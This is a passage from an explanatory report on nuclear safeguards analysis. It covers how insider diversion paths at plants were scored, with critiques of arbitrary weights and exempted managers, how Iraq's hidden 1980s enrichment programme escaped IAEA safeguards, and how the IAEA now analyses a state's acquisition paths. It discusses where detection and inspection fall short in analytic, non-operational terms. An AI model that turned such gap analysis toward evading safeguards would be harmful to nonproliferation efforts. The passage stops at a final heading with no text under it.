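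In the imaginary plant, one abnormal situation was the first sign of 14 paths. Detecting it depended on laboratory results, so analyzing samples faster would shorten the detection time for all 14. An analyst who listed the paths without their signs could easily have recommended 14 separate repairs. The team estimated the cost of two ways to speed up the analysis, and the managers chose the cheaper one.

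The team also has to show managers at least three "worst case" paths, which are those with the longest detection times for the most attractive material in the process. The team uses the score only to break ties. Ranking by detection time first is sensible because a reviewer can check the facts about the plant that determine it, such as when the next inventory is due, whereas the score depends on weights that somebody chose.

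### Arbitrary weights

Goodwin and colleagues state repeatedly that the weights measure difficulty from the thief's point of view, so a path with a score of 0.8 is not twice as likely as one with a score of 0.4. A particular thief may still choose a difficult path, for instance because it has the best chance of staying hidden.

The handbook states that the numbers were set "on an arbitrary basis after considering observations of actual facility operations". The Department of Energy then approved them. Nobody derived the 0.25 for collusion from data on how hard it is to recruit an accomplice. If it had been 0.2, path 16 would score 0.096 for metal, and no team would have to examine that path anywhere.

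Murphey and Schleter argued that the choice of weights matters little, because the weights mainly determine the order in which a team examines the paths and have no effect if the plant can cover every path. That is true of a team that works through the whole list, but in their own trial the weights also determined where the team stopped. A computer ranked 3,000 paths, and nobody looked closely at the 90 per cent that scored below 0.1. The other 306 paths were unevenly spread: 192 for feed and product material, 99 for recycled material, 14 for scrap, one for laboratory samples and none for waste.

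The cut-off does more damage than an arbitrary ranking alone, because paths that are harder to carry out also tend to be harder to detect. According to Goodwin and colleagues, a second insider belongs in a path only if this person opens a blocked route, delays detection or helps shift the blame further away. Altering records and leaving a substitute serve similar purposes. Each of these additions lowers a path's score, so the cut-off saves the team work but tends to remove the paths that would stay hidden longest. Some of them might have come first on the worst-case list, which ranks paths by detection time.

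There is a reasonable case for the cut-off, because a team of two or three people cannot examine everything, and a plant that has not yet closed its easiest paths should begin with those. Murphey and Schleter had also proposed taking a quick look at the paths just below the cut-off and reconsidering it if any of them seemed credible. The 1978 rule merely permits teams to ignore those paths. Murphey and Schleter had also asked for more information on the effect of other weights and other limits on amount and time. Four years later, Goodwin and colleagues still called the weights arbitrary.

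### People outside the analysis

The handbook exempts all corporate managers, the plant's own safeguards authority, and everyone above foreman in operations or engineering supervision. Goodwin and colleagues exempt upper management because its access to the accounts would probably let it conceal a removal completely. They do not claim that the people they exempt are more honest.

It makes sense to exempt people who control the accounts from the study, because the method tests whether the accounts would reveal a theft, and for them the answer is known in advance. But their paths belong in class 6, where nobody ever finds out, and leaving them out makes a plant look better than it is. A manager who reads that 95 per cent of paths are covered (an invented figure) would need to remember that the percentage excludes paths open to the people best placed to steal. The handbook does at least require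 the summary to list the assumptions of the analysis, including who was exempt.

The treatment of foremen leaves a smaller gap. The team considers what a foreman could do alone or in deliberate collusion, but not how a foreman might use authority to get an operator to help unknowingly. The method never counts unwitting helpers as colluders. Workers who follow a superior's odd instructions are familiar from ordinary fraud, and a theft that used one might not need the risky recruitment that justifies giving collusion a low weight.

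### Secret results

Goodwin and colleagues published the method, the weights and an imaginary example, but completed analyses were to be secret. They recommend classifying the working papers as "Secret/NSI" (national security information) because these describe how to steal material from a real plant. They recommend the same for the summary because it gives the number of weaknesses at the plant and examples of them.

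Although the work was secret, the Department's Office of Safeguards and Security was to review each analysis independently. The standard format and common list of paths made this easier, and reviewers could see which paths the team had rejected as well as accepted, and trace its sources. But the office had also supplied the list and approved the weights, so it was poorly placed to notice problems with either.

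Outsiders can examine the method and recalculate the score of path 16, but they cannot learn how many uncovered paths the teams found at real plants, or whether a later theft or near miss followed a path that a team had not listed. Murphey and Schleter published even their trial results only in distilled form, in that case to protect a company's proprietary information.

### Trials, a rival and a revision

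The trial had begun with the simple case of one employee who acted alone, made a single removal and could alter any record within reach. *Internal Control vis-a-vis Diversion Path Analysis* (Murphey and Schleter, 1973) describes this study, which used real production data and aimed to detect the loss of 500 grams within 24 hours.

The fuller 1974 account also covers repeated removals and collusion. Murphey and Schleter thank the staff of Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, for their help. They report that many gaps were easy to close once the team had found them. For example, a foreman could spot false entries by comparing the work instructions with a second copy kept out of the operator's reach. Murphey and Schleter conclude that plant staff could do a comprehensive analysis without excessive time and effort. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the Bureau's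 researchers had completed the path data and written the reports, although plant staff had supplied most of the information.

Staff later filled that gap by showing in tests that they could carry out the analysis themselves, according to the catalogue summary of an earlier edition, the National Bureau of Standards' *Diversion path analysis handbook. Volume I. Methodology* (1976).

The full procedure still took a lot of work, and its first users shortened it. In *Diversion Path Analysis at Savannah River Plant*, Schaumann and Stanford (1978), who worked for du Pont, applied it to parts of an enriched uranium facility in South Carolina. Their abbreviated version took less time and presented the results more clearly. They found the results helpful for evaluating and improving the facility's internal controls.

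Six and Nichols (1980), in *DOE Contractor Vulnerability Analysis*, report that the contractor EG&G Idaho tested diversion path analysis against a rival technique, Matrix Analysis of the Insider Threat, at a federal laboratory in Idaho. The contractor applied both to a storage area where its staff tracked material as separate items, and compared the technical results and costs. Six and Nichols recommended the rival technique for future analyses of such areas. Part of the reason may be that diversion path analysis mostly involves describing how material moves and changes form, and little happens to material in storage.

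Of these trials, the Idaho comparison also came closest to testing completeness, because it applied two methods to the same place. A better test would have two teams analyze the same process with the same method, without talking to each other, and then count the paths that only one team found. Both teams would receive the same general paths from the Department, but the specific paths would still depend on how inventive each team was.

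Other laboratories later built new tools for the same problem. Al-Ayat, Renis and Judd (1986), in *The Safeguards Evaluation Method for Evaluating Vulnerability to Insider Threats*, argued that protection against outsiders was reaching an acceptable level and that protection against insiders needed new approaches. Their laboratory, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, then developed a software package with Sandia National Laboratories. Renis, Saleh and colleagues (1989), in *A Comprehensive Method for Evaluating Safeguards Against the Insider Threat*, describe the part that deals with insider theft.

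The older method remained in use alongside these tools. In 1992 a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the company Proxemy Research reported using diversion path analysis at a plant that processed highly enriched uranium. The team streamlined the techniques to make the assessment faster but kept the same five steps.

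## Iraq's hidden programme and the paths inspectors had left out

The 1978 handbook left out senior managers, and the IAEA's analysis of what states might do had a similar but much larger gap. It covered nuclear material that a state had declared, but not a weapons programme kept entirely separate from that material. Iraq ran such a programme through the 1980s while under IAEA safeguards, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The case offers a rare chance to compare a list of paths derived through analysis with what a state actually did.

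### The boundary around declared material

A state with a comprehensive agreement promises not to divert nuclear material to explosives and to place all its nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA's 1985 booklet describes procedures for checking the first promise but states that there were none for checking the second. In particular, inspectors had no procedure for confirming that a state's opening inventory was complete.

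Analysts did consider secret plants, but only on paths that also involved a declared one. A state might send declared material to a hidden plant, or bring undeclared uranium into a declared reactor. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) says that the intervals between inspections were based on the assumption that a state might have hidden plants to process any material it took. But inspectors could detect such a plant only if material moved between it and a declared facility. A state that found its own uranium and processed it in secret would cause no anomaly in the accounts.

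The agreements also tied the maximum number of routine inspection days at a facility to the amount of nuclear material there. In 1982 the maximum for all facilities under safeguards was about 43,000 days a year. The IAEA and the states had agreed to use about a quarter of those days, and neither figure included any for undeclared buildings.

According to the booklet, this boundary existed because the agency's Statute did not allow it to search for clandestine nuclear activity. Carlson and colleagues give two more reasons. The agency thought at the time that a wholly separate programme would leave no signs that inspectors could detect with the methods they had, and that no government would accept "a kind of international police organization" whose inspectors roamed through sovereign states. The agency expected to hear about it if another country's intelligence service found something.

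### What Iraq had been doing

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) draws on IAEA reports, Iraqi documents and Albright's own part in the inspections. Iraq bought a research reactor from France in 1976, and Israel bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start. Iraqi scientists had estimated that it could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a significant quantity would have taken at least four years. Israeli estimates of its annual output were about four times as high. Iraq has always denied that it meant to use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons.

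After the bombing, Iraq decided to keep any work outside safeguards strictly secret. It spent more than a billion dollars on at least five methods of enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. The table shows how far each method had progressed when the war stopped most of the work, and whether the safeguards of the 1980s were meant to detect it.

| Route to weapons material | Position by early 1991 | Within the scope of 1980s safeguards? |
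|---|---|---|
| Plutonium from the French reactor | Ended by the 1981 bombing | Yes |
| Plutonium from a secret heavy-water reactor | Given low priority in the late 1980s | No |
| Electromagnetic enrichment | One plant behind schedule, a second awaiting equipment | No |
| Gas centrifuges | A few years from a working plant | No |
| Chemical enrichment | Close to the pilot stage | No |
| Gaseous diffusion and laser enrichment | Given low priority | No |
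| Highly enriched fuel under safeguards | Diversion ordered in August 1990, unfinished | Yes |

Electromagnetic enrichment was the most advanced of the secret routes. The United States had used the method to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and had later declassified much of the technology. Iraq planned two plants, each of which would make 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. At that rate, one plant would have taken a little under two years to produce a significant quantity.

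Some of the other methods were meant to support this one. According to an IAEA report, Iraq developed chemical enrichment to supply the electromagnetic plants with partly enriched uranium. Iraq estimated that this would have raised each plant's output to between 40 and 50 kilograms. An analyst who assessed the methods one at a time would have underestimated the programme, because the gain depended on using them in sequence.

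Of the routes Iraq was following in 1990, only the one in the last row of the table used declared material. After invading Kuwait, the Iraqi leadership ordered its scientists to build a weapon from the safeguarded fuel within six months. They were several months behind schedule when Allied bombing stopped them in January 1991. Under the IAEA's timetable, inspectors were to check unirradiated highly enriched uranium every month and irradiated fuel every three months. They would therefore have had a chance to notice the diversion before the six months were up, if Iraq still let them in.

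### How the programme came to light

In its ceasefire resolution of April 1991, the UN Security Council assigned the IAEA to map and neutralise Iraq's nuclear programme, with unconditional access to people, documents and technology. According to an IAEA account of the early work at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, bombs had hit every important building there. One group of inspectors located and measured the nuclear fuel while another searched the ruins for signs of secret work.

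Iraq tried at first to hide the whole programme. According to IAEA findings republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it stripped two sites of their electromagnetic equipment and kept inspectors away from the places where the equipment was hidden. Iraq admitted to part of the programme in July 1991, after a confrontation at one of those hiding places. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) credits the programme's discovery to unannounced inspections, information from other governments, study of Iraq's purchases, and swipe samples, which inspectors take by wiping surfaces to collect particles for analysis. Most of the hidden work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the centre where Iraq also kept declared fuel.

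Iraq kept its plan to divert that fuel secret until August 1995, when General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq tried to pre-empt what he might reveal by disclosing the plan, and it also handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents. By then, inspectors had been working for four years with powers that no ordinary safeguards agreement gives them.

### Unimagined, implausible or out of bounds

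A path can be missing from a list because nobody has thought of it, because analysts consider it implausible, or because they know of it but have no authority to look for it. Imagination or a better search method could fix the first problem, and ranking the paths again could fix the second. The third requires new powers and new sources of information, and adding more paths to the list will not fix it.

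The IAEA missed Iraq's hidden programme even though, as Carlson and colleagues confirm, it knew a state might run a wholly undeclared one. In 1985, six years before the programme was discovered, the agency called the lack of a procedure for finding undeclared material "both noteworthy and easy to understand". The enrichment methods were also already known, as the wartime history of the main one shows.

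The IAEA probably left out hidden programmes partly because people did not believe states would run them. Baute, who directed the agency's office for Iraq, writes that the international community seemed convinced that states would keep their promises under the treaty. But the agency was just as trusting about declared material, and it still planned for diversion in every country. Trust in governments therefore cannot explain why it planned for diversion and not for hidden programmes.

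Inspectors also missed Iraq's centrifuges, a more modern method than electromagnetic enrichment, so the choice of technology seems to have made little difference. They might still have dismissed electromagnetic enrichment because it was old and inefficient. Albright reports that Iraq liked the method partly because the main equipment was not on international export-control lists, but exporting countries draw up those lists, so the gap is weak evidence of what inspectors believed.

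The evidence best supports the third explanation, that the path was known but outside the inspectors' mandate. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded in 1995 that before the war the IAEA had neither the political backing nor the resources to look for covert facilities. Retired safeguards officials and IAEA staff have an obvious reason to blame the mandate rather than the analysts. The 1985 booklet is better evidence on this point because it was written before Iraq's programme was discovered, so it could not have been an excuse for missing it.

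The remit was less fixed than the booklet suggests, though. Comprehensive agreements already provided for special inspections, which could include undeclared locations after consultation with the state. According to Carlson and colleagues, the IAEA could in principle have used one in Iraq, but it had no information that pointed to a particular place. The agency had hardly any means of identifying places to suspect.

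The narrow remit also seems to have kept the agency from learning what it could detect, because analysts had little reason to work out what signs a hidden programme would leave when nobody was responsible for finding one. The agency had assumed that a separate programme would give inspectors nothing to observe, yet swipe sampling became one of their most effective tools. Baute adds that many open sources on Iraq existed in the late 1980s, and that the agency would have known more about Iraq's apparent intentions if it could have combined them with other governments' information and a fuller declaration.

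### New powers for inspectors

In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents its member states, reaffirmed that the agency could carry out a special inspection anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement if it had reason to suspect unreported nuclear activity. The agency soon found evidence of undeclared plutonium production in North Korea and asked to see what appeared to be waste stores. North Korea refused, and refused again when the agency invoked a special inspection in February 1993. The Board found the country in breach of its agreement, but North Korea still did not let the inspectors in.

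In 1993 the IAEA began a broader reform, Programme 93+2, which it planned to finish in time for the 1995 treaty conference. The agency wanted to be able to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. One part of the programme covered measures the agency already had the legal authority to take, and the other covered measures that required new authority.

The first part covered measures the IAEA could take under existing agreements. Analysts would study all the information they had about a state, and states would have to provide the designs of new facilities earlier. Inspectors would take environmental samples at declared facilities and make some visits unannounced. The Board took note of the plan for these measures in June 1995, according to an IAEA report (2013).

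The second part needed new authority, which the Board created in 1997 by approving a model for the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol reports much more about its nuclear research, manufacturing and trade, and gives inspectors access to nuclear-related locations beyond its declared facilities. Baute believes that Iraq could not have carried out most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had these powers. That is plausible, since they were already visiting the site. It is less certain that the powers would have prevented the work at the electromagnetic plants elsewhere in the country, because inspectors would first have had to find them.

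The protocol is also voluntary, so the old boundary still applies in any state that declines it. In 2020, Carlson and colleagues counted 63 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and nuclear facilities. The protocol was in force in 54 of them and provisionally applied in one more. Three had signed but not ratified it, and five had yet to negotiate one.

### A catalogue of processes and their signs

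With the new powers, inspectors needed a better idea of what to look for. Boyer and Disser (2018), in *IAEA Safeguards Aspects of, and Issues in, Uranium Mining and Ore Processing*, explain that the agency developed the physical model for this purpose under a task of Programme 93+2. The model describes, in several volumes, the nuclear fuel cycle, the series of steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel and waste. Only the agency's safeguards department may read it, but several publications describe its structure.

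Versino, El Gebaly and colleagues (2013) describe the IAEA's Physical Model as a hierarchy in *Integrating IAEA's Physical Model with JRC's The Big Table document search tool*. Each volume covers one step of the fuel cycle, such as enrichment or heavy-water production. In each volume, groups of experts list all the processes that could accomplish the step and divide some of them into sub-processes. The enrichment volume is 222 pages long, and the heavy-water volume is 24.

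The experts describe each process under up to ten headings:

- a general description of the process
- equipment made specially for it
- dual-use equipment, which also has ordinary industrial uses
- non-nuclear materials
- nuclear materials
- technology, training and research
- other things an observer might notice
- by-products and effluents
- end products
- relevance to weapons

The headings cover signs that would never appear in the accounts of a declared plant, such as purchases of unusual machine tools by a factory that may hold no nuclear material. The hierarchy also shows which steps can follow one another, and analysts now use it to trace a whole country's paths to weapons material.

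The model includes processes that are technically possible, whether or not any state seems likely to use them. This guards against the second kind of failure, in which analysts leave out a route because it seems old-fashioned or inefficient. Iraq's experience also influenced the tools around the model. Versino and colleagues linked it to a searchable document collection that includes a list of goods restricted or banned for export to Iraq. Some of these goods have become too common to stay on the general export-control lists, but they can still be useful signs.

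### How the model grades a sign

In the model, each sign is called an indicator and is rated strong, medium or weak, or occasionally less than weak. The rating depends on the indicator's specificity, which is how closely it is tied to one process. Equipment useful only for that process is a strong indicator, while a common industrial pump would be a weak one.

Probability theory offers a way to see what this rating captures. The weight of a sign as evidence for an activity is the ratio

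L = P(sign | activity) / P(sign | no activity)

L is the chance of seeing the sign if the activity is taking place, divided by the chance of seeing it if the activity is not. Suppose an analyst puts the odds of a secret enrichment plant at 1 to 100. A sign with L = 50 would raise them to 1 to 2, and a sign with L = 2 only to 1 to 50. Five independent signs with L = 2 would together raise the odds to about 1 to 3, since their combined L is 2^5 = 32. Real signs are seldom independent, because one ordinary factory might account for all five. The numbers here are invented, and the model's ratings come from the judgement of agency staff and consultants.

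A specific sign is unlikely to appear unless the process is under way, but the rating does not indicate how likely the sign is to appear when it is. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA Department*, propose a separate rating for how necessary an indicator is to the process. They point out that a state can make centrifuge rotors from a special steel or from carbon fibre, so neither material is indispensable. (Iraq had stocks of both.) An inspector who finds no carbon fibre has therefore learned little. Failing to find an indispensable item would be much better evidence that the process was not under way.

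The other proposed rating covers relevance to nuclear work in general. Uranium hexafluoride is a compound used in several enrichment methods and other steps, so its specificity to any one of them may be low. But an inspector who found it where none was declared would want to know why.

Reed and Feldman also criticise the model for concentrating on plants operating on an industrial scale. This focus can miss equipment used elsewhere, such as a machine that makes centrifuge parts, which would never be in the enrichment plant. They want each process described by phase, from research and construction through operation to what follows shutdown. Iraq's history supports them. In 1991 its enrichment programme consisted mostly of research, purchasing and unfinished plants, so an analyst looking for signs of a large operating plant would have found few.

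### Adding a new process

The hierarchy makes the model easy to extend. If somebody invents another way to enrich uranium, experts can add it to the enrichment volume, describe it under the same headings and rate its indicators without rewriting the volumes on mining or reactors. But they may have to revise the ratings of existing indicators, because a piece of equipment becomes a less specific indicator once a second process uses it.

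The IAEA asks member states to supply consultants, who work with its staff on the revisions. In 2013 the volumes on enrichment and conversion dated from 2008 and 2010, but those on mining, fuel fabrication, reactors and heavy water had not been revised since May 1999. The agency has since revised the mining volume. Neither Versino and colleagues nor Reed and Feldman describe a rule for deciding when a new process deserves an entry, or a deadline for adding it.

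Reed and Feldman write that the model covers "all possible nuclear fuel cycle steps", but it can include only the steps known to the experts who wrote it. If a state developed a new process in secret, the people who understood it best would be the least likely to serve as consultants. The model therefore guards less well against paths that nobody outside the state has imagined than against paths that analysts might dismiss.

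### Iran as a later check

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Natanz was to be a uranium enrichment plant, and Arak was the site of a heavy-water plant and a reactor.

The physical model already had entries for all of this. It was drafted in the late 1990s, and its volumes on reactors and heavy water were three years old when the news broke. Iran had not yet signed an additional protocol, so the case is little help in judging how well the new powers would have worked there. It does show that a path can be on the list while inspectors lack the information to find the site, and that this information may come from people who have never seen the list.

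Limited access continued to restrict what the IAEA could learn about Iran. Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011) reports that the agency described Iranian weapons research in detail up to 2003, but in much less detail after that. The agency acknowledged that it understood the later period less well because it had less information.

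## How the IAEA analyses a whole country's paths to weapons material

The physical model describes processes that any country might use. To plan inspections, the IAEA also needs to know which of them a particular country could carry out, in what order and how quickly. It works this out using acquisition path analysis.

The analysis is part of the State-level concept, which means planning safeguards around a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. The IAEA has used the term since 2004 and explained the concept to its Board of Governors in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Several member states asked for clarification. After six technical meetings with them, the agency answered in a much longer report, the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

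### The Safeguards Criteria

From the late 1980s, inspectors worked from the Safeguards Criteria, which specified how often and how thoroughly to check each type of facility and nuclear material. IAEA analysts had based these rules on diversion paths and conversion times.

How often the IAEA checked each category of material depended on that category's timeliness goal. Direct-use material is material that a state could put into a nuclear explosive without enriching it further or transforming it in a reactor.

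| Category | Examples | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use material | Separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium | One month |
| Irradiated direct-use material | Plutonium in spent fuel | Three months |
| Indirect-use material | Natural and low-enriched uranium | One year |

How thoroughly inspectors checked depended on the required detection probability, which the Criteria set at 90 per cent (high), 50 per cent (medium) or 20 per cent (low), according to the material and the purpose of the inspection. In the earlier example of a store with 100 containers of plutonium, inspectors must check 44 containers for a 90 per cent chance of noticing the loss of a significant quantity, 16 for a 50 per cent chance and six for a 20 per cent chance.

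The agency still uses the timeliness goals. On 30 July 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran by letter that the goal for highly enriched uranium was one month, and that verification of Iran's declared stock was therefore overdue (IAEA, 2025).

The Criteria listed activities but not the objectives behind them. The IAEA acknowledged in 2014 that, as a result, it had focused more on completing the activities than on achieving the objectives when applying the Criteria. A checklist has advantages, since anyone can see whether inspectors have completed it, and two countries with identical reactors can expect identical inspections. But inspectors could complete every check at a country's only reactor and learn little about whether the country could secretly process the spent fuel elsewhere.

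The Criteria also assumed that any state might have all the other capabilities it needed to make a nuclear explosive. This was cautious, but it led inspectors to pay as much attention to a reactor in a country that would need years to build a reprocessing plant as to a reactor in a country that could build one quickly.

Limited resources were another reason for the change. In the five years before the 2014 report, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 14 per cent and the number of facilities and other locations rose by 136, but the agency's resources did not keep pace. The agency named higher productivity as a key objective of the new approach. Miller (2018), in *Capabilities of the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool (APAT) for Integration of Multi-source*, calls the change a "paradigm shift" from prescriptive safeguards to a more flexible use of the agency's resources.

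### From a country's capabilities to a list of paths

For each country, a team of IAEA staff called a State Evaluation Group describes the country's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities. The group then works out every technically plausible path by which the country could acquire weapons-usable material, and breaks each path into steps. A path can include plants that the country is not known to have. In the agency's simplest example, a country has only a nuclear reactor, and the path is to divert the reactor's spent fuel and extract the plutonium at an undeclared installation. Each path ends when the country has material suitable for a weapon, so the analysis does not cover designing or assembling the weapon.

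Next, the group ranks the paths by their significance for safeguards and sets technical objectives for detecting the steps. In the country with one reactor, an objective would be to detect undeclared reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from irradiated fuel. The group then chooses measures that could achieve each objective, more than one if possible, so that it can compare their costs. For undeclared reprocessing, the IAEA suggests visits under the additional protocol, environmental samples from research institutions, and a study of what it knows about the country's research. An annual plan then sets out the work.

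The group also gives each objective a priority, which determines how often and how thoroughly inspectors pursue it. Objectives rank higher if they concern material that a state could readily turn into a weapon, or if they cover many paths. The group considers how well the agency could achieve each objective, too. This keeps inspectors from spending time on steps they would probably miss anyway, but it could leave a path almost unwatched if all its steps are hard to detect.

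The IAEA does the full analysis only for states with comprehensive agreements. In 2014 three states had agreements that covered only specified items, and five had voluntary agreements that covered selected facilities. For these eight, the IAEA uses diversion path analysis, which is limited to the items or facilities in the agreement. At a research reactor, for example, it identifies four paths: diverting fresh fuel, diverting fuel from the core, diverting spent fuel, and irradiating undeclared uranium to make plutonium. The analysis would not cover a programme kept entirely separate from the reactor, like Iraq's in the 1980s.

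### The IAEA's four-step example

The IAEA illustrates the full method with an imaginary country that has declared a research reactor and a conversion plant, which changes the chemical form of uranium. In one four-step path, the country diverts uranium from the conversion plant, makes it into targets (pieces of material to be irradiated), irradiates the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separates the plutonium by reprocessing. Each step has its own technical objective, which serves one of three general objectives that are the same for every state with a comprehensive agreement.

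| Step | Location | Technical objective | General objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking uranium from the conversion plant | Declared | Detect diversion of declared uranium | Detect diversion of declared material |
| Making targets | Undeclared | Detect undeclared target manufacture | Detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |
| Irradiating targets in the reactor | Declared | Detect misuse of the reactor | Detect undeclared production or processing at declared facilities |
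| Reprocessing the targets | Undeclared | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |

Safeguards in the 1980s already covered the two declared steps. The State-level concept adds objectives for the two hidden ones.

Since one detected step can expose a whole path, the agency does not need a high detection probability everywhere. If the chances of detecting the four steps are independent, the chance of detecting at least one of them is

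C = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

where p₁ to p₄ are the detection probabilities for the separate steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each is 20 per cent, the Criteria's "low" level. C is then 59 per cent. If inspectors raise the probability for one step to 90 per cent, C rises to 95 per cent.

But assuming that the steps are detected independently can overstate C. If the country makes the targets and reprocesses them in the same secret building, inspectors who do not know about the building will probably miss both steps. In the extreme case, they detect either both or neither, so the two steps count as one. With a 20 per cent chance of detecting each step, C then falls from 59 to 49 per cent.

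The agency also looks for hidden steps differently. At declared facilities, inspectors can audit accounts, measure material and compare the building with the design the country submitted. To find undeclared work, the agency relies more on information it collects at headquarters and on short-notice visits under the additional protocol. If a country has not accepted the protocol, the agency has the same objective but fewer ways to achieve it. It can ask for an explanation or, as a last resort, request a special inspection.

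### Leaving intention out

The analysis lists every path a country could technically follow, and both reports say that it involves no judgement about the country's intentions.

This rule makes the analysis easier for governments to accept, because the agency can study how a country might obtain material for a bomb without the country being under suspicion. It also makes the results easier to check, since experts from rival countries may well agree on whether a reactor could irradiate targets but would seldom agree on what its owner wants. The rule also protects inspectors against misplaced trust like that placed in Iraq before 1991. Governments can change their minds much faster than they can build plants, so a list based on capability stays valid after an election or a coup.

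The main drawback is that the amount of inspection depends on a country's capability. A country with a large civilian nuclear industry has many short paths and needs a lot of inspection, even if hardly anyone believes it wants weapons. A poorer country that is determined to get them may have only a few long paths. Those paths do not become shorter if its leader publicly calls for a bomb. Research on warheads would not shorten them either, because the analysis ends with the material. The agency can still examine such evidence separately, as it did with Iran's weapons research, and it follows up anomalies and inconsistencies in every country. The rule seems worth this drawback, provided that this separate work continues.

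Ranking paths is harder to do without assuming anything about what a state wants. *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* (2018), a proposal for software to support the analysis, describes ranking paths by how attractive they are to the state, which depends on the state's preferences. One government may want material quickly, while another may accept delay to keep its work secret. Analysts can avoid judging particular governments by assuming the same preferences for every country, but their ranking will then be wrong for a government with different priorities. Iraq, for example, insisted on strict secrecy after the 1981 bombing, so an analyst who ranked its options by speed alone could have put its secret enrichment work too low.

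### Coverage goals and Pathfinder

In 2019 the agency began a project to make its analyses more consistent across countries. It completed the project in 2023 and finalised a revised internal procedure in 2024. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how this procedure works.

The State Evaluation Group first estimates how long the country would need to complete each path. A path is near-term if it would take two years or less, medium-term if between two and five years, and long-term if five years or more. Each path then receives a coverage goal, which determines how much effort the agency must put into detecting it. Goals are higher for short paths, for sensitive materials such as unirradiated plutonium, and for sensitive processes such as enrichment. They also depend on the state's safeguards agreement and on the agency's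 conclusion about the state.

Next, the group assigns a performance target to each technical objective, so that the targets for a path's steps together meet the path's coverage goal. It considers which effective measures are available and how efficiently inspectors could use them. In the four-step example, it might set a modest performance target for finding a hidden target workshop and a higher one for the reactor. Because every path has to meet its goal, the group can no longer neglect a path whose steps are each hard to detect, as it could when it ranked objectives one at a time.

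Agency staff use a software tool called Pathfinder for these tasks. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) explains that a State Evaluation Group uses it to conduct the path analysis, apply the coverage goals in a standard way and assign performance targets. The tool then gives the minimum frequency and intensity of safeguards measures needed to meet those targets. The IAEA (2018) had already named the ability to derive frequencies and intensities from performance targets as one of its 15 highest-priority capabilities.

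Linking paths to inspections lets the agency explain why it makes a particular visit. Under the Criteria, an inspector might know that a store was due for a check every three months without knowing which path the check was meant to cover. With the new procedure, a reviewer can trace a planned inspection back through a performance target and a technical objective to one or more paths. The reviewer can also ask what would happen to those paths if the agency cancelled the visit.

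People still make important decisions when Pathfinder is used. The group selects the specific measures and can save effort by pursuing several objectives in one inspection or by combining visits to nearby facilities. Several levels of senior management and a departmental committee then review the approach before the head of the safeguards department approves it.

The new procedure has had little effect on the total number of inspections. The IAEA expects the average annual number of verification activities in the field to stay the same or fall for almost all the states concerned, with a limited increase for a few. The old approaches may already have been about right. The budget may also have influenced how high the agency set the targets, because it had to keep the work within its existing resources.

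### The dispute over discrimination

Under the Safeguards Criteria, countries with the same facilities could expect broadly the same inspections. The State-level concept lets the IAEA inspect one of them more than another, and a government that is inspected more than its neighbour may suspect political motives. This suspicion is harder to dispel because the IAEA also uses information from third parties, which can include other governments.

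In its 2014 response to member states, the IAEA promised to apply the concept consistently and without discrimination to all states with the same type of agreement. It said that it would take only six factors about a country into account:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the agency's conclusion about the state
- the nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of the national or regional system for nuclear accounting
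- the agency's ability to use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring
- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's experience of safeguards in the state

The agency says it assesses these factors objectively, does not use them to grade states and excludes political considerations. It also says that the concept gives it no new legal rights and is meant to make the best use of effort within each state, without shifting inspections from one group of countries to another.

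The first four factors are mostly matters of fact. Cooperation and past experience leave more room for opinion, although the IAEA gives fairly concrete examples of cooperation, such as whether a state submits correct reports on time and helps to resolve anomalies. Cooperation affects how the agency plans and evaluates inspections, not which paths it lists. An inspector who finds a government uncooperative therefore has no reason to add a path the country could not technically follow.

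By 2025 the IAEA was arguing that coverage goals allow it to "differentiate between States without discrimination". On this view, equal treatment means applying the same rule to every country, even if the rule leads to different inspections. That standard is reasonable, and the Criteria applied a similar one by requiring more frequent checks of plutonium than of natural uranium. A country can also influence some of the factors, for example by accepting the additional protocol.

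The standard is difficult for outsiders to check, though, because the safeguards approach for each country is an internal document. The agency consults each government about its own approach, and has explained the revised procedure informally to 25 members of the Board and other interested states. But a government that feels singled out would also need to see how the agency had applied the standard to other countries. The EU told the Board that it supports the State-level concept as a way to make safeguards more efficient and effective, and that it looks forward to more information as the approaches develop.

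If the IAEA published a full table of paths and performance targets, a government could see which steps inspectors were least likely to detect. But the IAEA could follow the example of the 1978 handbook and publish more about how it sets coverage goals, without releasing the results for any country.

### Expert judgement and completion times

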